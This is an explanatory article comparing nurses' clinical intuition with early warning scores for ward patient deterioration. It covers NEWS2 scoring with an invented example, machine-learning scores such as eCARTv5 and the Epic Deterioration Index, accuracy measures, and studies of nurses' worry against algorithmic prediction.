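# Nurses' clinical intuition and algorithmic risk scores in hospital escalation and staffing decisions

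## Who decides on a ward, and what a risk score tells them

Patients on general hospital wards sometimes get worse quickly, and the bedside nurse is usually the first person in a position to notice. Deterioration means worsening towards cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that it affects up to 5% of hospital patients and links delays in getting help to higher mortality and longer stays.

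Many hospitals now use vital signs and other data to compute an early warning score for each patient, which estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate. Some also use software to estimate how many nurses a ward needs. Experienced nurses often disagree with both kinds of estimate.

### One shift

On a surgical ward in the evening, each bedside nurse looks after a handful of patients and sees them more often than anyone else does. The nurse measures breathing, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation (how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen), gives medicines, talks to the patients and charts all of it in the electronic record.

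The charge nurse runs the ward for the shift, assigns patients to nurses and asks for more staff. Assignments depend on acuity, meaning how ill a patient is and how much nursing care they need. *Optimising Nurse–Patient Assignments* stresses mixing high- and lower-acuity patients in each nurse's assignment, because very ill patients wear nurses out. *Actual clinical leadership*, a study that involved shadowing charge nurses in an emergency department, describes staff in the triage area ringing to ask for more staff and the charge nurse sending someone over. Charge nurses often provide care that the team would otherwise miss, according to research reviewed in *Charge Nurse Perspectives on Frontline Leadership in Acute Care Environments*. Many take on the role without adequate preparation, and *Impact of a charge nurse development program on nurses’ confidence* lists prioritising and delegating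 among the skill gaps they report.

The physician decides on treatment but often covers several wards in the evening, and so depends on the nurse's call to learn that a patient's condition has changed.

Nurses' judgement and software both inform two of the decisions on such a shift. Escalation means calling a physician or emergency team to a patient, or moving the patient to a higher level of care, and it depends on whether that one patient is getting worse. Staffing means deciding how many nurses the ward has, and which ones. Some hospitals use workload tools to estimate the number. Because the supply of nurses is limited, assigning an extra nurse to the surgical ward means another ward does not get that nurse.

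### The team that answers the call

Most US hospitals have a rapid response team, a group with critical care skills that comes to the bedside when ward staff call about a patient who is getting worse fast. The older "code blue" team comes only once the patient's heart or breathing has stopped. PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019), a primer published on the US government's patient safety site, describes several kinds of team. Some hospitals send physicians and nurses, while others send a critical care nurse and a respiratory therapist, with a physician as backup. Some teams also visit high-risk ward patients before anyone calls.

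Any member of staff may call the emergency team. The usual criteria include a heart rate above 140 or below 40, a breathing rate above 28 or below 8 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) above 180 or below 90, oxygen saturation under 90% despite extra oxygen, and a sudden change in mental state. Significant concern about the patient is also enough. *Triggers for emergency team activation* (Chen, Bellomo and Hillman, 2010) reports that such concern was the most common reason for calls in the hospitals studied.

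Hospitals began to set up these teams in the mid-1990s. They spread in the United States after a 2005 safety campaign and after the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, set a 2008 goal requiring that staff have a way to call specially trained help directly. The evidence that they save lives is weaker than their popularity suggests. PSNet concludes that they slightly reduce cardiac arrests on wards and do not change overall hospital mortality. AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue*, a review by the federal agency that also funds PSNet, finds that the teams may greatly reduce both mortality and cardiac arrests. But its reviewers found no eligible randomised trials and rated the strength of that evidence as low, so the finding rests largely on comparisons that other changes in care could distort.

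A team can only help if someone calls it. AHRQ's reviewers report that calls still often come late or not at all because staff do not recognise the patient's decline. Early warning scores are an attempt to help staff recognise it.

### Scoring one patient on NEWS2

The best-known points-based score is the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body, introduced in 2012 and revised in December 2017 as NEWS2. The college's *The National Early Warning Score* still lists NEWS2 as the latest version, and NHS England has endorsed it for hospitals in England.

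A nurse can work out the score on paper. She or he gives each of six measurements 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the normal range, and adds 2 if the patient is on supplemental oxygen. The example below uses an invented patient, a 74-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery. Her points follow the Royal College of Physicians (2017) scoring chart.

| Measurement | 2 pm | Points | 6 pm | Points |
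|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Supplemental oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 94 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.4°C | 0 | 38.3°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **6** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what staff must do at each total score. At 2 pm, when the patient's score is 1, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more. The next measurements can wait four to six hours. At 6 pm, the score is above 5, the threshold for an urgent response. The nurse must tell the medical team immediately, ask for an urgent assessment by someone competent to care for acutely ill patients, and repeat the measurements at least hourly.

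If the nurse also starts oxygen and the saturation rises to 97%, the patient loses the point for saturation but gains 2 for the oxygen, which brings the score to 7. This is the emergency threshold, which calls for continuous monitoring, a more senior doctor, a team with critical care and airway skills, and a decision about moving her to a higher-dependency unit or intensive care. Any amount of oxygen adds the same 2 points, so a patient who needs more and more of it may score no higher. The College warned staff about this in COVID-19.

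None of her 6 pm readings looks alarming alone, and none meets the numerical criteria for calling a rapid response team, but the total score reflects all of them together. The College points out that a patient could in principle score 12 without a single extreme reading.

The College's working group chose the weights by reviewing existing scores, analysing a large hospital database and relying on its members' clinical opinion. Later data support the thresholds. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, 5.5% of those whose first score was 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more. However, *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and the College calls the score an aid to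 clinical judgement.

### Machine-learning scores and the alert

In a machine-learning score, software derives the weights from past patients' records. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe one that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for sale in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. They started from the records of 901,491 admissions and divided each stay into eight-hour blocks. The model used the data at the start of a block to predict whether the patient would die on the ward or go to intensive care before the block ended. Their method, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors that earlier trees left.

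The final model uses 97 inputs: vital signs and their trends, laboratory values, age, the time of day, and entries that nurses and respiratory therapists make in the chart. The most influential are the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, the oxygen the patient is receiving, and the heart rate. NEWS2 uses much of the same physiology. The model's gain over NEWS2 comes from recent history, finer weighting and the many less influential inputs.

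These scores also update automatically. eCARTv5 recalculates whenever a new observation enters the record. The Epic Deterioration Index is built into one of the most widely used US record systems. It recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group that uses it. But when a value is missing, eCARTv5 generally carries the last one forward, so a score at 3 am may be based largely on what a nurse charted at midnight.

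An alert is a message to staff when a score crosses a set threshold. People choose the threshold and who gets the message. eCARTv5 scores run from 0 to 100, and its developers use thresholds of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. Software at Duke University's hospitals checks for new data every 20 minutes and sends a page if the risk is above the threshold, according to Duke's innovation institute, DIHI. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, to spare staff repeated alarms. RWJBarnabas Health alerts its rapid response team directly when a patient reaches the highest-risk category, so the team can learn about a patient before the bedside nurse has decided to call. These alerts are mobile push notifications, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026).

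A nurse who doubts a NEWS2 total can add it up again, but can't recalculate the Epic index in the same way. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reported in 2021 that the company had not made the model's structure or parameters public. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues interviewed 15 physicians and nurses for *Be Really Careful about That* (2025). The clinicians found scores useful for deciding whom to see first, but asked to see the trend and the patient's background as well. One nurse pointed out that long-standing conditions can inflate a score.

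Some of what a nurse knows never reaches the model. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, said the record lacks things such as how patients answer questions and how they walk.

### Measuring accuracy

Four measures describe how well a score or a nurse identifies the patients who will deteriorate. This table uses invented figures for 1,000 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), of which 20 end in deterioration.

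| | Deteriorated | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| No alert | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients the score flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of stable patients it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, here 12 of 110, or 10.9%.

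So about nine alerts in ten concern a patient who stays stable, from a score with 90% specificity. The reason is the rarity of deterioration. A tenth of 980 stable patients is a far larger group than 60% of 20 deteriorating ones. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

where the rate is the share of patients who deteriorate. With a rate of 2%, this is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.098), or 10.9%. On a sicker ward, where 5% deteriorate, the same score would flag 30 true cases and 95 false ones, and 24% of its alerts would be right. The 8 patients who deteriorated without an alert matter too. Staff who take the absence of an alert as proof of safety will miss them, which is one form of automation bias.

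The fourth measure, the AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on a threshold. Pairing each of the 20 deteriorating patients with each of the 980 stable ones gives 19,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the deteriorating patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC cannot be calculated from the table, which records only which side of one threshold each patient fell on. A charge nurse cannot use the AUC to work out how many alerts to expect tonight.

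Real scores look much like the invented one. Edelson and her co-authors compared six of them on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system, counting a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as deterioration. For three of the scores, at thresholds that each caught about half the cases, they found:

| Score and threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
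|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, 94 | 0.895 | 52.2% | 97.2% | 17.3% |
| NEWS, 5 | 0.829 | 51.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 0.808 | 50.7% | 91.5% | 6.3% |

A score that is right about one time in six when it flags a patient has a specificity a few points higher than one that is right about one time in sixteen. Machine learning does not guarantee the better result, since the original NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, beat the Epic index. eCARTv5's lead calls for some caution because both papers list AgileMD, which markets it, among their authors' affiliations. Its results in the larger validation by Churpek and colleagues, at 21 hospitals, also call for caution, with an AUC of 0.834 and a positive predictive value of 9.0% at a threshold of 93.

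The percentages in the second table describe single moments. Over a whole hospital stay, a NEWS of 5 or more flagged 31.8% of the Yale patients at least once and caught 84.2% of those who deteriorated. At the high-risk thresholds, the median warning time from first alert to event was 11 hours for eCARTv5, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for the Epic index.

The Epic index performed poorly at Yale, but one of the more encouraging results so far comes from hospitals that used it. RWJBarnabas Health reported in July 2026 that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced the index with automatic alerts. The share of those patients' stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The study compared periods before and after the change, and the hospitals trained their staff at the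 same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the score alone. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm".

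## How experienced nurses notice that a patient is getting worse

Experienced nurses often worry about a patient before they can say what is wrong. This is usually called clinical intuition, a judgement reached by recognising a pattern, without deliberate step-by-step reasoning. The psychologist Herbert Simon explained intuition as a form of memory, in which a cue brings back stored information that supplies the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept this explanation in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition and Klein spent much of his studying experts who use it well. They compare a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill to anyone who notices that a friend looks tired.

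### From a cue to a worry

In the earlier invented example, the bowel-surgery patient's NEWS2 score rose from 1 at 2 pm to 6 at 6 pm. Her nurse, who has worked on the ward for ten years, might look in at 4 pm, when he isn't due to take any measurements.

1. He perceives cues. She answers him in two or three words, and her hand feels clammy.
2. He matches her, without trying to, to the many patients he has seen two days after the same operation.
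3. The match brings an expectation. By now she should be chattier than yesterday and keen to sit up.
4. She doesn't fit the expectation, and he starts to worry. If a physician asked him what was wrong, he couldn't yet answer.
5. He begins to reason deliberately. He takes her vital signs early, looks at her abdomen and checks whether a recent dose of painkiller could explain the change.

The sequence follows the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), published by Klein's company ShadowBox Training, describes one fire chief who told Klein that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. The chief then admitted that nobody had written the protocol down.

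According to Klein (2008), when experienced people recognize a situation as familiar, they simultaneously recognize which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are plausible and what action is typical. If events violate their expectations, they look for more information and reassess. Otherwise, they imagine carrying out the typical action and go ahead if it seems likely to work. If it would almost work, they adjust it, and if it would fail, they consider the next most typical action. They take the first workable option without comparing several. Klein's model combines pattern matching, which he calls intuitive, with imagining the action, which he calls analytical.

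Nurse worry belongs at the point where an expectation fails. The nurse has noticed a mismatch, and a mismatch can be plain well before its cause is. The imagining comes in when he thinks about phoning the physician. He can picture the physician asking for a blood pressure, so he takes one first. Nurses commonly use changes in vital signs to "package" a patient's decline for medical staff, according to research reviewed in *What factors influence ward nurses’ recognition of and response to patient deterioration?*

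Klein's team counted a decision wherever a novice might have acted differently, and by that count the commanders used recognition for 117 of 134 decisions. But the commanders were recalling incidents afterwards, and the people interviewing them had devised the model. The figure reflects how the commanders remember deciding and doesn't measure whether they decided well. There is some experimental support from chess, where Klein and others found that the first moves players thought of were much better than chance.

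### Benner's path from novice to expert

Within nursing, the best-known account of intuition is Patricia Benner's, published in 1984. It adapts a general theory of skill by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, and Gobet and Chassy, in *Towards an alternative to Benner’s theory of expert intuition in nursing*, summarise its five stages:

- **Novice:** follows rules that ignore context, such as calling for help above a certain heart rate.
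- **Advanced beginner:** starts to take the circumstances into account.
- **Competent:** plans the work consciously and deliberately.
- **Proficient:** sees the situation as a whole and which features matter, but still has to reason out what to do.
- **Expert:** grasps the situation and acts on it intuitively, and goes back to analysis when a case is unfamiliar or a first impression proves wrong.

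Benner and her colleagues defined intuition as "a judgment without a rationale". They also gave emotion a role that psychologists of expertise rarely give it. Anxiety gets in a beginner's way, while an experienced nurse can treat unease as information about the patient.

Gobet and Chassy, both psychologists, accept that nurses' intuition is real but think Benner's theory of it is too simple. Benner's team sorted nurses into stages by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, neither of which is a reliable guide to skill. A nurse may also be fluent with one kind of patient and hesitant with another, which makes it hard to assign the nurse a single stage. Experts also analyse more than the theory allows. In controlled experiments, chess players chose substantially worse moves when they had to do a second task while playing, which should not happen if recognition alone produced good play.

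Their alternative assumes that experts have the same narrow attention and short-term memory as everyone else, but also a large store of learned patterns. Some of these patterns grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A nurse might have one for the second day after bowel surgery, with slots for pain, appetite and how far the patient has walked. This explains the speed of the 4 pm worry and also allows for the checking that follows.

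Researchers studying nursing intuition have relied on interviews, surveys and observation and have run very few experiments. Interviews can show what nurses notice, but not how often they are right.

### What neonatal nurses noticed

In the best-known interviews, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) spoke to nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Kahneman and Klein report that when the researchers took them through particular babies they remembered, the nurses described a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training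 programme.

In a follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for up to two hours each about necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a baby's bowel. Each nurse described a baby she had correctly suspected of having the disease, and the interviewer drew up a timeline and asked what she had seen and thought at each point. The interviewer then asked for a case where her hunch was wrong and one where she had missed the early signs. Across all the incidents, the nurses changed their view of a baby 117 times, and Militello recorded which cues went with each change.

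The textbooks of the time did list the common signs. But they mostly didn't separate early signs from late ones, and they concentrated on the abdomen and paid little attention to the rest of the baby. The nurses' accounts sorted the signs into three groups:

| Early signs in the gut | Signs of infection | Late signs in the gut |
|---|---|---|
| Growing girth | Change in colour or poor circulation | Discoloured abdomen |
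| Milk or fluid left in the stomach | Change in activity | No bowel sounds |
| Hidden blood in the stool | More pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats | Hard or tender abdomen |
| Visible loops of bowel | Unstable temperature or changing oxygen needs | Visible blood in the stool |
| Vomiting | The "look" of the baby | Sudden worsening of any early sign |

Almost any early sign can have a harmless cause, and most babies on the unit show some of these signs at some point. An experienced nurse who sees one or two becomes mildly suspicious and looks for others. If two or more occur together with signs of infection, she will usually tell a doctor or the charge nurse. If she sees any late sign, she calls the doctor at once. The nurses' knowledge that was missing from the textbooks was largely about how the signs combine and the order in which they appear.

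Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the 5 with one to three years on the unit. Five nurses are too few to be conclusive, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that nurses progress slowly through Benner's stages. Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn this pattern.

These studies are all limited because the nurses already knew how each case had ended, and because people are poor at reporting the real causes of their own judgements. The cues are therefore the researchers' inferences from nurses' memories, but they are good candidates for teaching and testing. Nurse educators still use them that way. For example, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, combined the same interview method with a survey of expert opinion to design simulation training on sepsis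 in adults.

### What the nurse sees and what the record holds

The fullest list of cues for adult wards comes from the Netherlands. In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) drew on 18 studies to collect 170 descriptions of what had worried nurses. They merged these into 37 signs and grouped the signs under ten indicators. The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) uses nine of the ten indicators, leaving out "knowing without a rationale", or gut feeling. Nurses using the score record separately whether they are worried.

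The table compares the nine indicators with the numbers and fixed fields that a hospital record usually contains. Practice varies, and a nurse can type almost anything into a free-text note, but a score that uses only numbers and fixed fields does not take those notes into account.

| DENWIS indicator | Usually in the record | Usually missing, or only in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, oxygen given | Noisy or laboured breathing, inability to finish a sentence |
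| Circulation | Pulse, blood pressure | Pale or grey skin, clamminess, cold feet |
| Temperature | Temperature reading | Shivering |
| Mentation | Level of consciousness | Slower or vaguer answers |
| Agitation | Little | Restlessness, failure to get comfortable, pulling at tubes |
| Pain | Pain score, painkillers given | What is new or unusual about the pain |
| Unexpected trajectory | Laboratory results, blood sugar | A sense that recovery has stalled |
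| Patient indicates feeling unwell | Little | "I feel different", a feeling of impending doom |
| Nurse's subjective observation | Little | A change in behaviour, a look in the eyes |

Even when a record covers an indicator, it tends to include only what a machine can measure. Ziad Obermeyer gave two examples of what records miss, how a patient answers and how a patient walks. The way a patient answers falls under the mentation indicator. Gait has no indicator of its own, though some nurses in the review mentioned patients who would not get out of bed.

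Sensors can miss the early signs of some illnesses. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American about a chest sensor that managers said could help detect bleeding in the brain early. It tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, which Beebe said change late in this kind of stroke. It did not measure the earlier signs, which are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient.

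Many of the missing signs are also changes from what is normal for that person. Silence, for example, is more worrying in a patient who is usually talkative than in a quiet one. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, reviewed 22 articles and found that knowing the patient was fundamental to nurses' worry. They also warn that hospitals that rely heavily on agency nurses may lose some of this knowledge.

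Some of these omissions result from choices about what staff chart. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical patients, suggests adding DENWIS to electronic records because sensors can't collect the signs it covers. The Dutch national early warning score for children already counts staff worry as a risk factor, according to *Development of the national Dutch PEWS*.

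### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein argue that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had enough chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They expect a nurse's feeling about a sick baby to meet these conditions better than a trader's feeling about a share price, because illness gives early signs, whereas any public clue to a share's future is already reflected in its price.

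Ward nursing meets the first condition reasonably well. Early warning scores can flag many patients hours before they decline, which would be impossible if decline followed no pattern. However, most flagged patients stay stable, so the measured cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein note that statistical methods have an advantage with weak cues because they apply the cues more consistently than people do.

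The second condition is harder to meet. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) followed 3,522 patients on three Dutch surgical wards, of whom 102, or about 34 per ward, died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. A nurse who worked a quarter of the shifts and had a quarter of the ward's patients would have been caring for about two of them when this happened. This understates the practice nurses get, since they also learn from fevers, bleeds and confusion that staff treat on the ward. But two cases in a year or so are too few for a nurse to become expert in the rarest and most dangerous events.

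Nurses often learn quickly whether they were right to worry about acute decline. A patient who looks grey at 4 pm may be in obvious trouble by 6. In other cases the nurse never finds out, because the patient gets worse after the shift ends, or goes to intensive care and no one reports back. If the nurse calls early, the physician treats the patient and no crisis follows, the nurse can't tell whether the patient would have recovered without treatment.

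Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. In a milder version that could happen on any ward, a worried nurse checks a patient's vital signs more often, finds more abnormal readings as a result, and feels vindicated.

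This kind of skill therefore probably varies between tasks and settings. An early review of research on experts listed nurses both among the professions that show real expertise and among those that perform poorly, depending on the task. A nurse with ten years on a surgical ward has good grounds for a hunch about a surgical patient, but much weaker grounds when covering a heart ward for a night.

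### Is "intuition" more than a flattering name?

Some nursing scholars have wanted to drop the concept of intuition. Gobet and Chassy cite a 1993 critique by I. English among those that would scrutinise it at best and reject it at worst. Byrne and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, concede that nurse worry "remains poorly defined". Their own definition, a sense of knowing the patient that works through "assessing, sensing, recognising, and processing", covers most of what a nurse does at the bedside. Claims about such a loose term are hard to disprove, because a nurse can remember the hunches that came true as intuition and forget the rest. Some definitions even require intuitions to be right more often than not, which makes intuition reliable partly by definition.

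Nurses also cannot tell good hunches from bad ones by how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he knew each one well enough to predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he kept feeling that he knew. He and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how neatly information fits together, even when the information is scant and poor. A physician on the phone with a nurse should give more weight to how many similar patients the nurse has seen than to how certain the nurse sounds.

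Nurses can record their worry before anyone knows the outcome, and this is the best reply to the sceptics. In *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2018) analysed a year of such entries from three surgical wards. Nurses recorded worry on 605 (about 3%) of the 18,727 occasions when a patient's vital signs were normal. They called a physician 62 times, and more than half of those calls led to an intervention that the researchers counted as necessary. Nurses therefore worried selectively, and not only in response to abnormal vital signs. Similarly, in the 2017 analysis, among patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, nurses were more likely to have worried about those who later had a serious event. These findings don't show whether worry predicts deterioration as well as a score does, but entries like these make it possible to test that.

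With the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale, a newer Belgian tool, nurses rate nine signs from 0 to 2, and a total of 5 or more indicates high risk. In *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) object that its developers never clearly separated "present" from "very present", so two nurses could score the same patient differently. They add that changes in skin colour are harder to see on dark skin and that some patients can't say how they feel. In *The content validity of the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS)*, a Utrecht University thesis, nurses at two hospitals rated every DENWIS indicator as relevant except agitation, which scored 0.77, just below the cut-off of 0.79.

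## How accurately nurses' worry predicts deterioration, compared with scores

Psychologists were comparing experts' predictions with formulas long before hospitals had early warning scores, and the formulas were usually at least as accurate. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book that gathered about 20 such comparisons, which covered outcomes such as students' grades and prisoners' conduct on parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula was at least as accurate as the experts in every one. It also describes a later review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, in which the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts were in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports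 that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that their advantage held however experienced the experts were.

Grove and Meehl's explanation is that experts give facts the wrong weights and, as Kahneman and Klein also noted, apply those weights less consistently than a formula does.

Experts usually reply that they can spot the exceptions. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Grove and Meehl agree that anyone would ignore the formula in that case, but they argue that experts see such exceptions far too often. An expert who departs from the formula in a few cases will beat it overall if those departures are right more often than wrong. Experts don't beat it overall, so their departures must tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl concede that a few good departures could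 be hidden among many careless ones, and they knew of no study that had separated the two.

The cast is a special case because nobody can doubt that it is there or what it prevents. There is almost as little doubt about a patient who has just vomited a lot of blood, but much more about one who "looks wrong".

### The nurse and the software know different things

In most of those 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. Grove and Meehl left out studies in which each side had information the other lacked, as happens on a ward. The nurse can see that a patient is grey and struggling to finish a sentence, while the software has every laboratory result, the trend over the past day and weights derived from hundreds of thousands of earlier admissions. The studies therefore can't establish whether the nurse or the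 software will predict deterioration better.

Extra information rarely put the experts ahead, which is some reason for caution about the nurse's extra information. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. But an interviewer is guessing at future behaviour from an impression, while clammy skin can be a direct sign of failing circulation. An emergency may also not show in the vital signs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a patient having a heart attack with a NEWS below 5.

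Grove and Meehl also distinguish information from the method used to combine it. A nurse's note can go into a formula like any other fact, so even if nurses combine facts less well than software does, their observations may still improve the software's predictions. The most useful studies therefore test worry and a score on the same patients, separately and together, but only some studies do this.

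### Where clinicians' judgement did well

The most striking figures come from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. For *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units to give every patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift, and again whenever their view changed. A 0 or 1 meant the nurse didn't think the patient was currently deteriorating, and 2 to 4 meant increasing worry that the patient was. The ratings covered 3,551 hospitalisations and 31,159 patient-shifts. They were not in the medical record, and the researchers had not told the physicians about them.

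Nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers assessed each case without knowing the nurse's rating. They confirmed a case if at least two of them agreed that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician at the bedside. They confirmed 380 cases, or 77%. The rate was 79% for cases identified by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% for those identified by other nurses.

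The paper calls these percentages accuracy, but they are closer to a positive predictive value. They show how often a worried nurse was right, not how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed. They also can't be compared with the 6% to 17% that scores achieved at Yale, because only a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care counted there, while the Mayo reviewers counted much milder problems.

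Transfer to intensive care is a stricter test. On an average day, 0.15% of the Mayo patients went to intensive care, compared with 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4 and 5.8% after a 4. Worry was therefore very informative, although about 94% of patients with the highest rating did not go to intensive care in the next day. The AUC for transfer within 24 hours was 0.96 with all five levels and 0.92 when the researchers merged them into three.

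Romero-Brufau and colleagues ran no early warning score on their own patients, so their study can't support their conclusion that worry is more accurate than most published scores. AUCs vary from one hospital to another, as eCARTv5's did. The study's 24-hour window also has no minimum warning time, so if a nurse raised the rating to 4 shortly before the patient left for intensive care, it still counts as a correct prediction.

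Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues made a direct comparison in 2016, using the same 3,522 Dutch surgical patients as their 2017 analysis. Once a shift, nurses recorded whether they were worried and scored the nine DENWIS indicators. The researchers tested how well these entries and the routine vital signs predicted the 102 unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive or high-dependency care.

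| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Worry alone | 0.81 |
| The nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early warning score alone | 0.86 |
| Indicators plus worry | 0.87 |
| Indicators plus worry and early warning score | 0.91 |

Worry alone predicted deterioration a little less accurately than the score. The combination predicted it better than either, so the nurses must have known something that the vital signs did not show. The size of the gain is less certain, because the data come from one hospital and 102 events are not many for a formula with up to eleven inputs.

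*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, a follow-up at the same kind of ward, examined whether nurses' worry wastes physicians' time. It covered 46,571 sets of measurements from three wards over a year. The 605 worries about patients with normal vital signs led to only 62 calls to a physician, of which at most about 30 were unnecessary. The researchers say they could not determine whether nurses overused medical help. As vital signs worsened, worried nurses called more often and more of their calls led to treatment.

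Physicians' judgement predicted sepsis better than scores did in one study. Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, studied 2,484 critically ill patients at one emergency department. Fifteen minutes after each patient arrived, a physician used gestalt, or overall impression, to rate the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. These ratings had an AUC of 0.90 for a discharge diagnosis of sepsis, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learning model built from the same hospital's data and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores.

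The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, believes the result but lists several problems with it. At 15 minutes the charts held enough data to calculate the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older points-based score, for only 59% of patients, and another of the tools for only 2%. Asking physicians about sepsis may have made them think of it. The discharge diagnosis is also a doubtful standard, because some patients may have developed sepsis days later, and an emergency physician who suspects sepsis may write it in the chart and so influence the discharge diagnosis.

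### Where nurses' judgement added nothing

In *Data vs. Intuition*, Edelson, Carey and colleagues at the University of Chicago compared nurses' intuition with two risk scores, MEWS and an earlier version of eCART that used 27 vital signs and laboratory values. When a patient counted as high risk, the nurse filled in a form that included a choice between "stable/expected" and "managing instability". The researchers used this choice to measure intuition and analysed 14,265 patients from 2019 to 2021.

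Of the patients whom nurses labelled unstable, 12.1% deteriorated during their stay, compared with 7.0% of the others. But the label was a poor predictor of death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours, with an AUC of 0.56. The AUC was 0.78 for eCART and 0.72 for MEWS. Adding the nurses' label lowered these to 0.75 and 0.71.

That drop is odd, because a well-fitted formula would give a useless input almost no weight and perform about as well as before. The drop may come from how the researchers combined the two. Some of the study's authors also helped to develop eCART. Even allowing for both points, the label did badly on its own.

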